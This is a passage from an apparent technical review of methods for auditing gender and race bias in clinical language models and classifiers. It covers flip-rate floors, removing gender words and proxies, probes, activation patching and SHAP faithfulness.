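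Two checks by Yang and colleagues give reasons to trust the paraphrase method despite these problems. They first swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, far more often than after a paraphrase. They then added one year to the patient's age, which had almost no effect on answers to the same question. The method can therefore detect very large effects and rarely gives false positives, but these checks do not show that it can detect small effects.

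### When a test finds no difference

Flip rates are especially bad at revealing small effects in models that answer with some randomness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out why. Suppose a model recommends intensive care with probability p for the male version of a case and q for the female version. If a researcher runs each version once, the chance of a flip is

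p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

Half the term in square brackets is the average flip rate between two runs of the same text, called the instability floor. The gender effect, p − q, adds only its square to this floor. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the floor is 0.49 and the expected flip rate is 0.50, so a gap of 10 percentage points in access to intensive care would raise the flip rate by one percentage point.

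Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness. They recommend a signed test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. For an agent that triages, orders tests and prescribes in 16 invented cases, the floor ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, so a single floor is not suitable for every decision.

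Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Young and Matthews (2026) took this approach with 17 models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They varied the patient's race and sex, either stated outright or suggested by a name, and compared each version with the White male version of the same case, run with the same random seed.

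No difference in the larger of Young and Matthews's two studies survived correction for multiple testing. All differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a 0–10 scale. The evidence on opioid decisions was much weaker. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so Young and Matthews report that they detected no difference but do not claim that none exists.

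A gender swap and a paraphrase can change equally many answers but have different consequences. Suppose each changes the triage level of 100 patients in 1,000. If the paraphrase makes 50 cases more urgent and 50 less urgent, no group loses out overall. If changing the patient to female makes 80 cases less urgent and 20 more urgent, women will wait longer. DeepSeek's triage levels in the previous section showed a tilt of this kind. Changes that favour no group are also a safety problem, since a patient's triage level should not depend on how a nurse phrases a sentence.

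### Controls in triage audits from 2026

The three recent triage audits discussed here use several kinds of control, but none matches its edits with paraphrases. *EQUITRIAGE* ran identical texts through one model twice, which accounts for that model's randomness but not for its sensitivity to wording.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a larger study from the MedPerturb group, again finds that models are more sensitive to gender and tone than physicians are. To check that the edits had not changed the clinical picture, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. On these cases, physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points, while one DeepSeek model lost 14.2 points. But the small change for physicians was almost guaranteed, because the cases were selected for physicians' stability. The DeepSeek model also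 lost more than 12 points under every type of edit in the full analysis, which suggests that it is sensitive to edits in general rather than to gender specifically.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how much an added phrase can change a model's predictions even without randomness, though they did not test gender. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on paediatric triage and ran it five times on 352 cases, and it gave each case the same triage level every time. Yet adding a line saying that the patient spoke English changed 6.3% of the levels, and a line saying that the patient needed an interpreter changed 5.4%. Anyone who had tested only the interpreter line might have reported a bias against families who don't speak English.

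Comparing two similar phrases is more informative than comparing a phrase with nothing. In the Qwen model before fine-tuning, the English line lowered the predicted urgency of 14.2% of cases and raised it for 4.8%. The interpreter line lowered it for 8.8% and raised it for 17.1%, so the content of the phrase clearly mattered. For the same reason, a gender audit should compare "Sex: female" with "Sex: male" rather than with a note that omits the patient's sex.

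### Classifiers with no random sampling

A fixed classifier, such as the anxiety models in the children's study, normally gives the same output every time for the same note. In the formula for flips, p and q can then only be 0 or 1, so the instability floor is 0 and every flip comes from the edit, which makes repeated runs of each note unnecessary. The main tests in *Compared to What?* work the same way because they use the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

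If replacing "she" with "he" changes a classifier's logit, that alone shows that the classifier relies on that word in that note. A paraphrase that leaves gender unchanged helps show whether the classifier responds to gender or is sensitive to any rewording. In the toy classifier, rewording "constant worry" as "persistent worry" doesn't change the logit, while swapping both gender terms lowers it by 1. In a real classifier, both edits would probably change the logit.

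Running a fixed classifier takes little compute, so an auditor can make 20 paraphrases of each note instead of one and see where the gender swap's effect ranks among theirs. The signed regression needs only the logits and a mix of girls' and boys' notes. A consistent β across hundreds of notes would be good evidence of a gender effect, even if most paraphrases moved individual logits further than the swap did.

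As in earlier sections, the auditor should cut each note to fit the classifier's token limit before editing it, leaving room for a longer paraphrase. The auditor should also keep in mind that retraining the classifier with another random seed could change β.

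## Removing gender terms and retraining the classifier

An auditor can test whether words like "she" and "Emily" matter by deleting them from the notes given to a trained classifier, or by deleting them from the training notes and training a new classifier. Deleting them from the input, as group deletion and the blind prompts in *EQUITRIAGE* do, tests whether the existing classifier uses them. Retraining measures how well a new classifier can predict without them, and the results can differ because the new classifier can learn from other words that carry the same information.

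Removing gender terms from a trained classifier's input leaves its weights unchanged, so any change in its output comes from the edit. But as in any deletion test, the output may change because the edited text is unfamiliar rather than because gender information is missing. Retraining on the edited text lets the classifier adapt to its style, but it can also change every weight, partly at random, so a fair comparison needs several training runs with the gender terms and several without.

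### How a proxy takes over

Suppose an anxiety classifier has the logit −2 + 2w + s, where w is 1 if the note contains "worry" and s is 1 if it contains "she". Suppose also that every girl's record in the training data mentions cheerleading and no boy's record does. A classifier retrained without "she" can learn the logit −2 + 2w + c, where c is 1 if the note contains "cheerleading".

| Child | Original classifier, full note | Original classifier, "she" deleted | Retrained classifier, "she" deleted |
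|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, "worry" in note | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Girl, no "worry" | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Boy, "worry" in note | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boy, no "worry" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Removing gender terms from the original classifier's input shows that it relies on "she". Retraining without those terms leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparing only the accuracy of the two classifiers would wrongly suggest that the original did not rely on the word. The retrained classifier no longer relies on gender terms, so replacing "she" with "he" has no effect, but it still gives girls a higher probability than boys with the same symptoms.

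Real proxies are weaker. Suppose that cheerleading appears in 80% of girls' notes and 20% of boys' notes, and is related to anxiety only through gender. Among equal numbers of girls and boys whose notes mention worry, the best retrained classifier predicts 0.685 for notes with "cheerleading" and 0.546 for notes without it. The average prediction is then 0.657 for girls and 0.574 for boys, a gap of 0.083, or 36% of the original 0.231. Removing the gender terms has narrowed the gap, but each additional proxy can restore more of it.

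Researchers call leaving out a protected characteristic "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says this reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because of proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features can reveal gender even when no single feature does.

### Trimming words from hospital notes

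Minot and colleagues, whose list of gendered words appeared in the first section, removed those words from hospital notes in steps and retrained classifiers at each step. To decide which words to remove first, Minot and colleagues ranked all words by frequency, once in women's notes and once in men's, and compared the ranks with a measure called rank-turbulence divergence:

D = [(α + 1) / α] × Σ_τ |1/r_{τ,1}^α − 1/r_{τ,2}^α|^(1/(α+1)).

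Here r_{τ,1} and r_{τ,2} are the ranks of word τ in the two sets of notes, and α controls how much rare words count. The team set α to 1/3, which makes the factor in front 4 and the outer exponent 3/4. Each word's term in the sum is its contribution to the divergence. The contributions below follow from the formula and the published ranks for MIMIC-III, rounded to whole numbers.

| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | Contribution |
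|---|---|---|---|
| "wife" | 5,545 | 246 | 0.73 |
| "husband" | 495 | 5,114 | 0.53 |
| "flomax" | 17,521 | 4,096 | 0.24 |
| "hypothyroidism" | 1,240 | 2,920 | 0.24 |
| "cervical" | 1,554 | 1,552 | 0.002 |

"Cervical" contributes almost nothing, presumably because it can refer to the neck as well as the cervix. Doctors often prescribe Flomax for prostate problems. "Prostate", "breast" and "osteoporosis" also rank near the top, so the method removes clinical terms early.

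The team removed the words that contributed most to the divergence until they had eliminated 10% of the total, then 20%, and so on. Eliminating the first 10% required removing only 268 words. They trimmed the whole collection before dividing it into training and test notes, so each new classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of text.

At each step, they trained classifiers based on Clinical BERT to predict the patient's gender and each of the ten most common diagnoses. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

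| Share of divergence removed | Gender prediction (MCC) | Diagnosis prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.67, depending on the diagnosis |
| 10% | about 0.2 | largely unchanged |
| 70% to 80% | about 0 | most diagnoses lose 5% to 40% of their score |

For atrial fibrillation in men, the MCC was 0.48 before and after the first step. Six of the ten diagnoses showed no notable loss until the team had removed about 80% of the divergence. Urinary tract infection was the exception, and the classifier lost all ability to predict it at the heaviest trimming. This infection was the hardest diagnosis to predict from the start, and the only one with more female than male patients.

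These results suggest that hospitals can hide most of the gender signal with little downside, but another experiment gives reason for caution. The team deleted 20 hand-picked gender words from a smaller collection of about 1,300 notes and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text.

| Model | Gender words kept, 1 pass | Gender words deleted, 1 pass | Gender words deleted, 10 passes |
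|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

After one pass through the training notes, deleting the gender terms seemed to have removed all information about gender. After ten passes, BERT had recovered nearly all of its score using the remaining words. The model updated its weights once every 48 notes, so one pass through this collection gave it fewer than 30 updates. That was enough to learn to use "she", but apparently not enough to find the subtler clues. A low gender score on notes without gender terms is therefore convincing evidence that the information is gone only if longer training does not raise the score.

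A more flexible classifier may also detect information that a simple one misses. In work on chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers recovered demographic information that linear ones had not.

### Pronouns that the classifier never saw in training

Minot and colleagues trimmed the test notes as well as the training notes. If a hospital neutralises only the training notes, words like "she" will first appear in the classifier's input once it is in use. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023) tested this case in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*. They trained classifiers to predict depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse or another psychiatric disorder from MIMIC-III notes. They represented each note as the average of its word embeddings, which came from one of four ready-made sets, two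 of them trained on clinical or biomedical text.

The team trained each classifier on four versions of the notes: the originals, copies with gender words swapped, neutralised copies, and the originals plus the swapped copies. To neutralise a note, they replaced "he" and "she" with "patient" and "his" and "her" with "its", and removed "male" and "female". They tested every classifier on pairs of notes that differed only in gender words. The table gives the flip rate, averaged over the four sets of embeddings.

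| Training notes | Depression | Other psychiatric disorders | Alcohol abuse | Substance abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Swapped | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Neutralised | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Original and swapped | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Neutralising gender terms helped the alcohol abuse classifier but made the depression classifier worse. The training data probably explain the difference. The alcohol set had 50 men with the condition but only 10 women, so a classifier could learn to associate "he" with alcohol abuse. Swapping the gender terms reversed the bias, and neutralising them removed most of it. The depression set had 90 patients of each gender with the condition and 90 without, so gender was of little use for predicting the training labels.

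The bias in the depression classifiers probably came from the embeddings, which reflect associations in their training text. In the embeddings trained on news articles, words for depression lie closer to female words than to male ones. A classifier that has learned to respond to "depressed" may therefore also respond a little to "she", even if it never saw "she" in training. With these embeddings, the flip rate for depression rose from 4% to 25% after neutralisation. For one patient's note, the original classifier gave a probability of depression of 0.51 with female pronouns and 0.48 with male ones. The neutralised classifier gave 0.64 and 0.48.

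Training on both versions of each note worked much better because it gave the classifier explicit evidence that changing the pronoun does not change the diagnosis. It did not reduce accuracy either, with an average F1 score of 0.70 compared with 0.68 for the original notes. The test sets were small, though. One alcohol classifier's 14% flip rate, the highest for any classifier trained on the original notes, was 30 of 210 pairs. A classifier trained on both versions can also still use proxies such as "Flomax", which stay the same in both copies.

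Neutralising the notes when the classifier is used would also remove these flips, because the two versions of each note would become identical. The neutralised classifiers in the children's anxiety study had the same mismatch between training and test notes.

Sogancioglu and colleagues also checked whether neutralised notes still reveal gender. They trained gender classifiers on these notes, tested them on the original notes, and averaged the shares of women and men that each classifier identified correctly. The classifiers scored 0.32 to 0.37, where guessing would give 0.50. The team concluded that too little information remained to infer gender, but scores this far below chance mean that the classifiers were consistently wrong, and reversing their answers would give 0.63 to 0.68. The test notes also still contained pronouns, so the result does not show what the neutralised text reveals.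 Testing on neutralised notes would have shown this.

*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) clearly demonstrates this problem. The researchers replaced the sex cues in clinical vignettes with those of the opposite sex and asked GPT-4o-mini to guess each patient's sex. Its AUC, the chance that it rated a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, was 0.18. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

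### What redacted notes still reveal

Some proxies are medical facts. A prescription for Flomax suggests that the patient is a man, and a diagnosis of osteoporosis suggests a woman. Other proxies come from how a hospital organises care or how clinicians write. In the children's anxiety study, the youngest girls and boys tended to attend different clinics, and boys' notes were longer on average. A classifier might detect which clinic a child attended from the wording of the clinic's template, even without being given the clinic's name.

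In Duong and colleagues' vignettes, GPT-4o-mini guessed sex with an AUC of 0.89 when the text was de-identified but still contained pronouns and family words. Four methods of neutralising or masking those words lowered the AUC only to between 0.72 and 0.74. GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the reference labels for these vignettes, which makes the exact values less certain. Still, the remaining AUC suggests that much of the information about sex lay outside those words.

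Race is a useful comparison because English has no pronouns for it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from nurses' notes about more than 57,000 patients at two hospitals, and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUC only to 0.73.

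Some of the predictive words have medical explanations. For example, "sickle" predicted that a patient was Black, and Black patients have higher rates of sickle cell disease. More troublingly, "bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. A classifier that uses such words may be learning from gaps in care.

Doctors could not find these clues. Forty-two physicians each read ten of the redacted notes. They identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said they were guessing for about three quarters of the notes. A clinician who checks a list of influential words for signs of bias may therefore see nothing wrong.

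Adam and colleagues then simulated the effect on treatment. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, gave a random half of them an imaginary condition, and assigned treatment for it less often to Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and these treatment decisions preserved part of the disparity, much like the weaker proxy in the cheerleading example. When the treatment rates differed by 30 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by nearly 10.

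People do somewhat better with gender, at least in text that patients write themselves. *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* (Andersson, Salander and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 130 students read letters by 81 Swedish cancer patients describing their diagnosis. The researchers had removed gender words, sex-specific symptoms and references to women's clinics or urology departments. The students identified the writer's sex correctly 61.7% of the time. They associated short, factual letters with men and long, emotional ones with women.

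These cues misled readers about women who did not fit the pattern. When a woman described her diagnosis in two matter-of-fact sentences, only 5 of 60 readers recognised her as a woman. Women wrote all six letters with fewer than 30% correct answers. A classifier that used tone as a proxy for gender would probably make similar mistakes, treating some women as men.

Tone is a much weaker clue in notes by clinicians. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, counted words in 1.8 million intensive care notes. Positive emotion words made up 2.15% of the words in women's notes and 2.13% in men's, while words for the body made up 1.86% in women's notes and 1.90% in men's. These differences are statistically significant, and Markowitz interprets them as evidence of bias. But in notes of average length, women's notes contain only about one extra positive emotion word in every 18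 notes. A classifier could not infer much about an individual patient from emotion words alone, though it could combine them with many other weak clues.

How much gender information remains also depends on the type of document. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every male term to its female counterpart. A small BERT-type model had predicted gender with 99.9% accuracy from the letters with pronouns, but its accuracy was 63.3% after retraining on the altered letters.

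The model was less accurate than always answering "male" would have been, since 69% of the letters were about men, though the paper describes its accuracy as well above chance. A fairer measure is the average of the shares of women and men it identified correctly, which was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The letters therefore contained a weak signal of gender. Words such as "humanitarian" pointed towards women, and words such as "combat" towards men.

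Alexander and colleagues next masked the most revealing of these words and retrained the models again. The F1 score of the BERT relative, averaged over both genders, fell from 0.58 to 0.55, while Llama 2's fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They present Llama 2's larger drop as evidence that it had relied heavily on the masked words. But its overall accuracy rose to 69%, and the average of its accuracy for women and its accuracy for men was exactly 50%. A model that called every applicant male would get the same scores, so the drop probably reflects failed training rather than reliance on the masked words.

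The gender signal is much weaker in these letters than in the hospital notes that Minot and colleagues used. One likely reason is that recommendation letters do not list the applicant's diagnoses and medications.

### The case for and against removal

Removal makes most sense for names and pronouns in tasks where gender has no clinical relevance. It takes little effort and stops a classifier from learning crude associations, such as the one between "he" and alcohol abuse. The simulation with redacted nurses' notes suggests that removal can reduce a disparity even when proxies remain. It can also have little effect on clinical accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.0% of medical exam questions correctly both before and after Duong and colleagues neutralised the remaining sex cues.

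Removing proxies as well discards much more useful information, because many of them are facts about the patient's health. Without words like "prostate" or "Flomax", the classifier lacks part of the medical history. Even a pronoun can matter for interpreting a result. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but counts as mild anaemia in a man. A classifier without information about gender has to make the same prediction for both patients, which will be less accurate for at least one of them. Average accuracy over all patients and diagnoses can hide these losses.

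Removing every trace of gender may also be unnecessary. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. It reports that one model had small fairness gaps for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, even though its internal data strongly revealed patients' demographics. Even when gender can be predicted from a note, a classifier may not use it to predict a diagnosis.

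Another objection is that removal makes later audits harder. If the notes contain no gender terms, a gender swap changes nothing, so the flip rate is always zero. Attribution scores can highlight only proxies, which reviewers may not recognise. If the hospital has also deleted the gender field from its dataset, nobody can compare error rates for women and men. A disparity caused by proxies could then persist unnoticed.

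A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping each patient's recorded gender in a separate file, available to auditors but not to the classifier. Auditors could then compare how many sick girls and sick boys the classifier misses before and after gender terms are removed. They could also train a separate model to predict gender from the redacted notes and inspect the words it uses to find any remaining proxies for gender.

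## Changing gender inside the model

A gender swap cannot show whether a classifier infers a patient's gender from words that remain in neutralised notes, such as "hysterectomy". A researcher can test for this by changing the classifier's activations, the numbers it calculates for each token at each layer.

The toy classifier from the earlier sections shows why this could work. Its logit is −2 + 2w + g, where g is 1 if the note contains "Emily", "she" or both. Suppose the model calculates g partway through and stores it. Setting g to 0 then lowers the logit by 1, however many names and pronouns the note contains. If "cheerleading" also raised g, the same change would remove that proxy's effect too. In a real model, nobody knows in advance where gender is stored, or whether it is stored in one place at all.

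### Reading gender and using it

Researchers often use a probe to look for information about gender in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from those activations. Researchers save one layer's activations for notes about women and men, then train the probe to predict the patient's gender. If the probe succeeds on new notes, the activations contain information about gender.

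This does not show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. For example, the toy classifier might store a second copy of g that has no effect on the logit. A probe could read the child's gender perfectly from that copy, but changing the copy would not alter any prediction.

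An intervention tests whether changing a model's activations changes its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares interventions with probes in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the model's answer, although probes could read the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the object activations, but these activations no longer affected the answer.

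In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model that judged whether statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

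Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the team repeated the test with five random seeds, the contrast shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%. The test also had a built-in bias towards features chosen for the model's sensitivity to them. Still, the result shows that a probe is a poor guide to which features a model uses.

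A probe can also find the wrong direction in the activations even when the model does use the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that standard regression probes read a variable well from a small transformer, but that changing the activations along the probes' directions did not have the expected effect. Someone who tried to erase gender along such a direction might leave much of it in place and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it.

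### Activation patching

Activation patching needs no probe, because it copies activations from one run of the model into another. For a clinical classifier, it works as follows:

1. Write a female and a male version of a note that differ only in the patient's gender terms and have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the classifier on both versions and save the activations.
3. Run the female version again, but at one layer replace the activations of one or more tokens with those from the male run.
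4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record the logit.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

With f as the logit, the share of the gender effect that a patch transfers is

share = [f(patched) − f(female)] / [f(male) − f(female)].

The share is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it produces the same logit as the male version. In the toy classifier, the logit is 1 for the note about Emily's worry and 0 for the male version. Copying g from the male run lowers the logit to 0, so the share is 1. Replacing only the first-layer activations for "she" with those for "he" gives a share of 0, because "Emily" still sets g to 1. Patching one token at an early layer therefore has the same weakness as deleting one word.

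The formula's denominator is the effect of swapping gender in the text. If a researcher copies the activations of every token at a layer, the share is always 1, because the remaining layers then repeat their calculation for the male note. Patching between two versions of a note therefore adds little to the evidence that a classifier relies on gender terms, and mainly shows where the gender information travels. For example, in a BERT classifier that bases its prediction on one marker token, patching could show at which layer gender information passes from the pronouns to the marker.

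### Adding gender to neutralised hospital notes

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, saved the activations for "Male" and inserted them while the model processed other texts. This variant does not copy activations between two versions of a note, and it can also test neutralised notes.

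They first asked language models to invent patients with a given disease. For each token and layer, they measured how much the patch raised the probability that the model would write "Male" as the patient's gender:

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability before the patch and p* the probability after it. The best place to patch was usually the last token of the disease's name. The team patched only the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The table shows the share of invented multiple sclerosis patients who were male.

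| Model | Layer patched | Before | Patch at its original size | Patch scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 18 | 6% | ineffective | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 39 | 10% | 96% | 96% |

Changing a single layer was enough to change most patients' gender in all four models, though two needed a stronger patch than the sentence itself produced. The layer was near the start in Llama and closer to the middle in the others.

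Patching also worked with a word that only implies gender. When the team took the activations for "prostate" from a request for a patient with prostate cancer and scaled them up, the patch made all of OLMo-7B's patients male. The same patch changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing. This is good evidence that different words can activate a shared representation of gender, at least in this model.

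The team then tested whether gender affected a clinical prediction in one model, OLMo-7B. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced gender terms with "patient". They ran the model on each summary twice, once with a "Male" patch and once with a "Female" patch, to predict whether the patient was at risk of depression. They doubled both patches in size and inserted them at layer 18 on the last token of the prompt.

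| Comparison | Difference with patches | Difference when the prompt stated the group |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 ± 2.2 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 ± 5.8 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

The model predicted a risk of depression more often with the "Female" patch. This result closely matches the one for stated gender, so it is less likely that the patch merely disrupted the model. Both runs also received the same kind of patch, so general disruption should partly cancel out. But patches from any two contrasting words, such as "Tall" and "Short", might also produce a difference. Testing several such pairs would show whether a 3.5-point difference is unusual, much as a paraphrase control does for edits to the text.

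In a second test, the models listed possible diagnoses, and the rank of the correct one differed by an average of 0.24 places between male and female patches. The team drew all 500 lists for a single patient with a cough, so the result is weak evidence about other patients.

### Race was harder to locate

Patching a single layer usually changed race less reliably than gender. In OLMo-7B, patches at several tokens affected the race of invented patients, at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. Patching neighbouring layers together often worked better. OLMo-2-32B tended to describe patients with sarcoidosis as Black, and patching one layer produced the intended race in 6% of cases, compared with 76% for eleven layers. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more spread out than information about gender.

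Some of their detailed results fit this explanation poorly. When they tried to make OLMo-7B's hepatitis B patients Hispanic, patching layer 4 alone succeeded in 98% of cases, patching three layers in only 20%, and the widest patch in 97%. If the only problem were that one layer held too little information, adding two more should not have made the patch so much worse.

A representation that is hard to locate can still have a large effect. In the depression test, the average difference was larger for race than for gender, though the difference for race also varied more.

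### Do SHAP scores predict the effects of steering?

Interventions can also check attribution scores. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP scores for a model's internal features predict the effect of steering those features, which means raising or lowering their activations. They used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, and single sentences from film reviews.

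They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2. They trained a linear probe on these features to predict whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

Rank correlation measures how closely the scores match the effects. It is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The "importance" correlation ignores the signs of the scores and effects, while the "direction" correlation includes them.

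| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network as the probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP scores modestly predicted which features mattered, but did not predict whether those features made the output more positive or negative. The probe's own weights predicted direction much better, which is odd because SHAP calculates its scores from those weights.

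The way the researchers averaged the scores probably explains this. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score over many sentences is

average score = β × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the background sentences),

where β is the feature's weight. The background sentences serve as SHAP's reference input. Both groups were random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, and its mean activation is 0.30 in the test sentences and 0.32 in the background. Its average score is −0.04, although the feature always pushes the probe towards "positive". The correlation of −0.054 therefore does not show that SHAP gets the direction wrong in individual sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores and effects within each sentence, using only active features and removing them one by one, the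 correlation for direction was 0.144, which is still weak.

In an audit of gender terms, positive and negative scores for "she" could cancel out when averaged across notes. Averaging the scores separately for notes with and without the word would prevent this in a linear classifier.

Otherwise, the study has limited bearing on scores given to words. The SHAP scores explained a probe, but the steering effects came from GPT-2 itself, which may not use the same features. By contrast, an auditor who applies SHAP to an anxiety classifier explains the same model that makes the predictions. The study also covered only one small, old model and a task unrelated to medicine.

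When the probe was a neural network, the three attribution methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input) agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the effects of steering. If an audit uses all three and each gives "she" a high score, that agreement alone is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the word.

### What else a patch changes

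Patching can put a model into a state that no real note would produce. Ahsan and colleagues had to double the "Male" activations to change the gender of OLMo-7B's invented patients, and an ordinary mention of a man may never affect the model that strongly. Even a patch of normal size can create a contradiction if one layer indicates a man while other tokens still carry information from "she". Copying activations between closely matched notes, without scaling them, reduces the problem. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that their model still gave valid answers after each intervention and that its activations changed only slightly.

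Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, show how different the effects of adding and removing a feature can be. In each of two Gemma models, they used a probe to find the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. When they strengthened it, the share of patients whom the model considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. They chose the strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so these figures show the effect the feature can have when it is strongly amplified.

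Removing race features had almost no effect on more realistic tasks. The researchers changed only the stated race in hospital summaries and measured the larger model's "yes" logit minus its "no" logit for the risk of uterine fibroids. This value differed by 0.51 between the Black and White versions, and removing nine race features narrowed the gap by only about 0.05. The model therefore relied on the stated race, but mostly through something other than those features. Likewise, if intervening on one representation of gender had little effect, that would be weak evidence that a classifier does not use gender.

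The feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it might therefore have made patients seem belligerent partly because the model associated them with drug use or incarceration. A gender patch could have the same problem. Activations for "prostate" carry information about cancer and urology as well as maleness, so if patching them changes a predicted diagnosis, the change might have nothing to do with gender. The evidence for a gender effect would be stronger if patches from several unrelated male terms all changed the prediction in the same way.

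Patching requires access to the model's weights and software that can change its calculations partway through, so outside auditors of a commercial system usually have to edit the notes instead.
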